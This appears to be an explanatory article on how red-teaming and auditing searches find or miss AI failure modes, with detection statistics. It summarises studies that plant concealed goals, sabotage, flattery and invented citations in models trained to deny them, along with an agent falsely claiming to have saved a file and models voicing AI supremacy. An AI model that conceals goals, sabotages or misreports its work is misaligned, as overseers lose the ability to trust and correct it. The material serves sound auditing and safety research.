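Let g be the chance that a test triggers a particular failure mode, and s the chance that the judge flags the resulting failure. If both stay the same throughout the search, g × s replaces the failure rate p in the earlier formula for the number of tests. For example, if one test in 1,000 triggers the mode and the judge flags only 5% of those failures, the tester needs 59,914 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. If g or s is zero, no number of tests will find the failure mode.

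When the list omits a failure mode, g is zero or close to it. Suppose a chatbot forgets a safety warning only after thirty turns of conversation, and every category on the list consists of single messages. Running ten times as many single messages will not reveal the failure. This limitation affects enumeration most directly, but it also affects bandit rules that choose among listed categories and quality-diversity searches on grids fixed in advance.

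In an adaptive search, g can start above zero and then fall. Suppose each of the first 500 tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the mode, after which the search settles on a different weakness and stays there. With a perfect judge, the chance of finding the mode is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, whether the search stops at 500 tests or continues to 5,000. Splitting the 5,000 tests into ten separate searches of 500 would raise that chance to 99%.

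Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a July 2025 experiment in which an AI agent investigated a model trained to keep a goal secret. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses and found the goal in only 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. At a 13% success rate, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the gain.

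Both strategies miss a failure mode that the judge never recognises. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that an AI judge misses defects when the evidence is in an environment it cannot see. If an agent says it has saved a report, for example, a judge that reads only the conversation cannot tell that the file is missing. Adaptive search also treats the unflagged failure as a pass and moves away from it, whereas enumeration leaves a record of responses across the whole list, which a person could read later.

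| Why the search misses the mode | Strategy most affected | Effect of more tests | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list omits it | Enumeration and any search over a fixed list | Little or none | Sample outside the list and add categories |
| The search settles somewhere else | Adaptive search | None once it stops exploring | Restart from different tests |
| The judge doesn't recognise it | Both | None if the judge never flags it | Show the judge more evidence and have people read some passing responses |

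The discovery probability covers only failures that the current generator can trigger and the current judge can flag, so a low value does not rule out any of these problems.

### How instructions shape the search

Testers often pass a category list to the generator as written instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. It identifies 13 ways the exercises differed, including how long the instructions were, whether they used examples and how precisely they named a risk. Some instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others gave a full taxonomy with criteria for each harm.

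They then took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets. For example, the broadest version might cover physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the most specific one a particular way of causing death. The same model wrote and refined 100 prompts from each set. They ran each prompt on five target models, for 22,500 tests in total, of which 20,812 produced usable results.

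| Description of the risk | All tests | Autonomy harm | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 18.3% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Middle | 16.1% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Most specific | 17.3% | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Overall, the broadest and most specific descriptions produced higher failure rates than the middle level. But the rise at the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the failure rate fell with each increase in detail, so the overall figures don't support a general rule against moderate detail.

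The differences are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The statistical model accounts for differences between templates, kinds of harm and targets, but it treats the 100 prompts written from one set of instructions as independent, when they probably have a lot in common. However, the main patterns appeared again when a frontier model rewrote the instructions and wrote the tests.

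Instructions with examples had a failure rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions with explicit definitions of harm had a lower rate than those without, 15.1% against 18.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the generator a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger refusals. This is possible, but they did not test it by adding or removing examples and definitions. They compared the five original templates as written, and the averages imply that each comparison was between two templates and three. There are ten ways to choose two templates out of five, so even if the two with examples had the highest failure rates, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

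The study measured success but not novelty, so its results don't show whether the 21.7% contained more or fewer failure modes than the 14.4%. Examples might raise the failure rate by encouraging the generator to write variants of them, which would be a form of collapse. The claim by Feffer and colleagues that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" is better supported.

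*STAR*, an older project by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), looked directly at the spread of tests. The researchers gave 225 people structured assignments to test a Google model. A program wrote each assignment by filling in a template with a rule to break, a level of hostility, a use case and sometimes a demographic group to target. The testers chose their own topics within the assignments and produced 8,360 conversations.

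Weidinger and colleagues compared these with Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker tests and a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention, both open-ended, and with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, compared them by embedding, and sorted them into 20 topic clusters. The table is calculated from their published counts. Variety is the average categorical distance, with each cluster as a category.

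| | Anthropic, open-ended | DEF CON, open-ended | STAR, structured | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the largest cluster | 21% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Variety across clusters | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Share in the advice and software clusters | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 43.6% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not give broader coverage than structured ones. By this measure, the open-ended exercises were slightly broader, but the differences are small and the exercises also differed in their testers and targets. The clearer benefit of structure was control over which topics testers explored. STAR's most common topics were gender stereotypes and racial bias, as its assignments intended, while the open-ended exercises clustered around topics that nobody had singled out.

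The last row of the table matters more for missed failures. Two clusters, one of requests for advice and recommendations and the other of questions about software and images, together made up 44% of the conversations that users flagged but only about 1% of those in each exercise. Differences in what testers could do and what they were looking for explain some of this gap. STAR's testers could not upload files, and users may flag a useless answer that a red team looking for social harms would ignore. Still, neither kind of instruction led many testers to the subjects that users flagged most.

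STAR also shows that the choice of raters affects which failures are found. Raters from the group under attack found a violation in 50% of the hate-speech conversations they judged, compared with 41% for other raters. They were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. A panel without such raters might have passed some of these responses, however many tests it reviewed.

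### Defining the failure after looking

A tester can also look at a model's ordinary output before deciding what counts as a failure. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, divide the work into three steps:

1. Explore: collect a large sample of the target's outputs, group them by embedding, and draw from every group so that common kinds of output don't crowd out the rest.
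2. Establish: have people label the sample, and train a classifier on their labels to act as the judge.
3. Exploit: train a generator to find more of the failures that the judge has learned to recognise, with an added reward for variety.

The researchers used this method to look for false statements by GPT-3. While reading the sample, they found that many statements were opinions, too vague to check, or too obscure for most people to know, so they added the label "neither" to "true" and "false". Two people then labelled each of 20,000 statements, and the combined labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither.

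For comparison, they trained another judge on CREAK, an existing set of claims labelled only true or false. This judge marked 61% of the original sample as false, and 95% of the outputs after the search. But those outputs were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, and the judge had no label for such text. With the three-label judge, the share marked false rose from 30% to 74%, and the outputs were largely about American politics, often on subjects associated with misinformation.

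The 74% still comes from the judge, which recognised only 44% of false statements in a separate check. The new label made the judge harder to fool, but not accurate, and several of the published outputs are too garbled to be clearly true or false. The search also needed its reward for variety, because without it the generator wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

The exploration improved the definition of a failure that the team already had in mind. Casper and colleagues leave the harder case to future work, in which the tester starts with no idea what the failures might be. Rare behaviour would be hard to find in that case. A random sample of 20,000 outputs has a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs at least once in about 6,700 outputs, but it will often miss anything much rarer. Someone also has to notice the behaviour, which in this experiment took 40,000 human labels.

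### Searching over kinds of request

A newer method has a model write the categories during the search. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for plain-language descriptions of ordinary requests that often lead to bad answers. A category might be "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many users could send a request that fits this description, whereas a search over exact wordings may find a prompt that nobody would type.

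Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each of 1.4 million public requests by ten attributes, such as topic, tone or format. One model was then trained to write realistic categories from these attributes, and another to write realistic requests for a given category. A separate model, the judge, scores how badly an answer violates a written principle. A category's score is the average of the judge's scores over 16 requests.

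The first algorithm, Category-Level Reinforcement Learning, trains the category writer:

1. The category writer proposes a group of categories.
2. The request writer produces several requests for each, and the target answers them.
3. The judge scores the answers, and each category receives the score of its worst answer.
4. Training makes the category writer more likely to propose categories that scored higher than the others in the group.

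Rewarding the worst answer led to categories with higher average scores than rewarding the average score did. The request writer doesn't change during training, so it isn't rewarded for strange wording. The categories can still become very narrow, sometimes with ten or more attributes.

The second algorithm, Query-Category Iteration, involves no training during the search:

1. Write one request for each of 240 random categories, and keep the five requests with the worst answers.
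2. Ask a language model what those five have in common, and write the answer as a list of attributes.
3. Form new categories from subsets of these attributes, and add some random categories.
4. Write one request for each, keep the five worst from the old and new requests together, and return to step 2.

Trying subsets helps separate the attributes that matter from those that happen to be present. Suppose all five requests are in Chinese, ask for a list and concern the distant future. If requests without the list format get equally bad answers, some of them will enter the top five, and the next description will leave out the list format. With five attributes, the algorithm tries 40 subsets of each size and 40 random categories in every round.

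This search depends heavily on its starting sample and settles quickly. Rahn and colleagues therefore run 15 copies from different starting points and report the best category that any copy finds. The copies use 15 × 240 = 3,600 tests per round, so the budget of 102,400 tests lasts about 28 rounds.

The baseline draws categories at random from the original category writer. At 16 requests per category, the same budget covers 6,400 categories. The table gives the highest category score for GPT-4.1 Mini, averaged over three runs. Higher scores mean worse violations, and scores for different principles are not comparable.

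| Principle | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or support for AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No encouragement of illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both algorithms also beat random sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B. Across the 12 combinations of model and principle, Category-Level RL had the higher score in seven and Query-Category Iteration in five. Query-Category Iteration improved faster when the budget was small. These scores have no natural unit, so they don't show what share of answers were failures. They also describe only the best category from each search, so they don't measure how many different weaknesses the search found.

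The full specification has 12 principles taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Besides the three in the table, they cover abuse, conspiracy theories, racism, sexism, cruelty, unethical behaviour, self-preservation, and claims to have a body or a life history. Rahn and colleagues searched for violations in seven models, the four above plus Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The searches had an optional filter that gave the lowest score to any request that openly asked for bad behaviour.

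In one of the more surprising categories, Llama's answers often included AI ruling or wiping out humanity when users asked in Chinese for a detailed timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. The language, list format and subject all mattered. A person listing risks might well include "support for AI supremacy", but would be unlikely to think of testing for it with Chinese timelines.

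Such a category can matter even if few requests fall into it. If one in 100,000 requests does and the model fails on 40% of those, a service that handles ten million requests a day will produce about 40 of these failures daily.

The method can discover new kinds of request, but its judge still needs a written principle. An agent that forgets to save a file breaks none of the 12 principles, so nothing directs the search toward that failure. Some violations are also debatable. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, wrote fondly about its childhood. Rahn and colleagues count this as a false claim to a life history, but many readers would accept an invented narrator in an essay. The search is also unlikely to find failures that need several turns, because the training data contains only the first message of each conversation.

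### Planting failures and counting the misses

Testers normally can't count the failures they missed unless someone else first plants failures in the model without telling them what they are.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, made 24 flawed copies of eight models that predict the outcome of a stroke. Each copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times, choosing its own queries. A script audited each copy once, following a fixed procedure for the same three kinds of flaw.

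The script found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra found 23 in each of its three runs, for a total of 69 out of 72, and always missed the same one, the smallest of the reversed effects. So when a list contains the right kinds of failure, simple enumeration can match or beat a very capable adaptive tester. The script's perfect score still leaves some uncertainty, since a method that misses 11% of such flaws would find all 24 about 6% of the time.

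GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15% described something that wasn't found in the model at all. The script's reports all passed, though it was designed around nearly the same criteria. Liu and Yang point out that GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about kinds of flaws that aren't named in advance.

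Other experiments come closer to that case. Anthropic built a second agent that holds hundreds of varied conversations with a model without knowing what is wrong with it. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Because ten is a small number, the 95% range for the share found would be wide, from 35% to 93%, even if the behaviours were a random sample of possible ones.

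In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, using four training methods for each, and trained the resulting 56 models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times, with ten guesses per run. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

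The researchers then gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a program that had tested each model using a fixed set of 106 starting instructions. The success rate fell to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that most of the instructions concerned high-stakes sabotage, so they didn't cover much of what the researchers had planted. The transcripts also distracted the agent. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as before, and half of those runs followed up ideas from Petri such as self-preservation.

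Yet the fixed instructions helped with some behaviours. The agent with Petri's transcripts recognised a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent without them. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent with the transcripts succeeded in 37 runs and the agent without them in 60. If runs were independent, two runs without the transcripts would catch the agreeable model 46% of the time, while one run with them and one without would catch it 74% of the time. Either plan would catch the animal-welfare model at least 97% of the time. Across these two behaviours, switching methods for the second run would therefore work better than repeating the first.

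*AuditBench* also contains a failure that the search reached but the investigator did not recognise. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery and gave the wrong answer. More transcripts of the same kind would probably have led to the same mistake.

The most successful tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. It raised the share of runs that reached a correct answer to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the strictest training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

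People may catch some of what an agent overlooks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal this, and three successes are too few to estimate a miss rate.

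A developer could use planted failures to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a search finds seven of ten planted failure modes and 14 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the model has about 14 / 0.7 = 20 natural modes, and the search has missed six. With the 35% to 93% range for the share found, the search could have missed between one and 26. The true number could be higher still, because training a single behaviour into a model may leave traces that make it easier to find than a natural failure. Developers can also plant only failures they have thought of, so their list can have the same gaps as the tester's.
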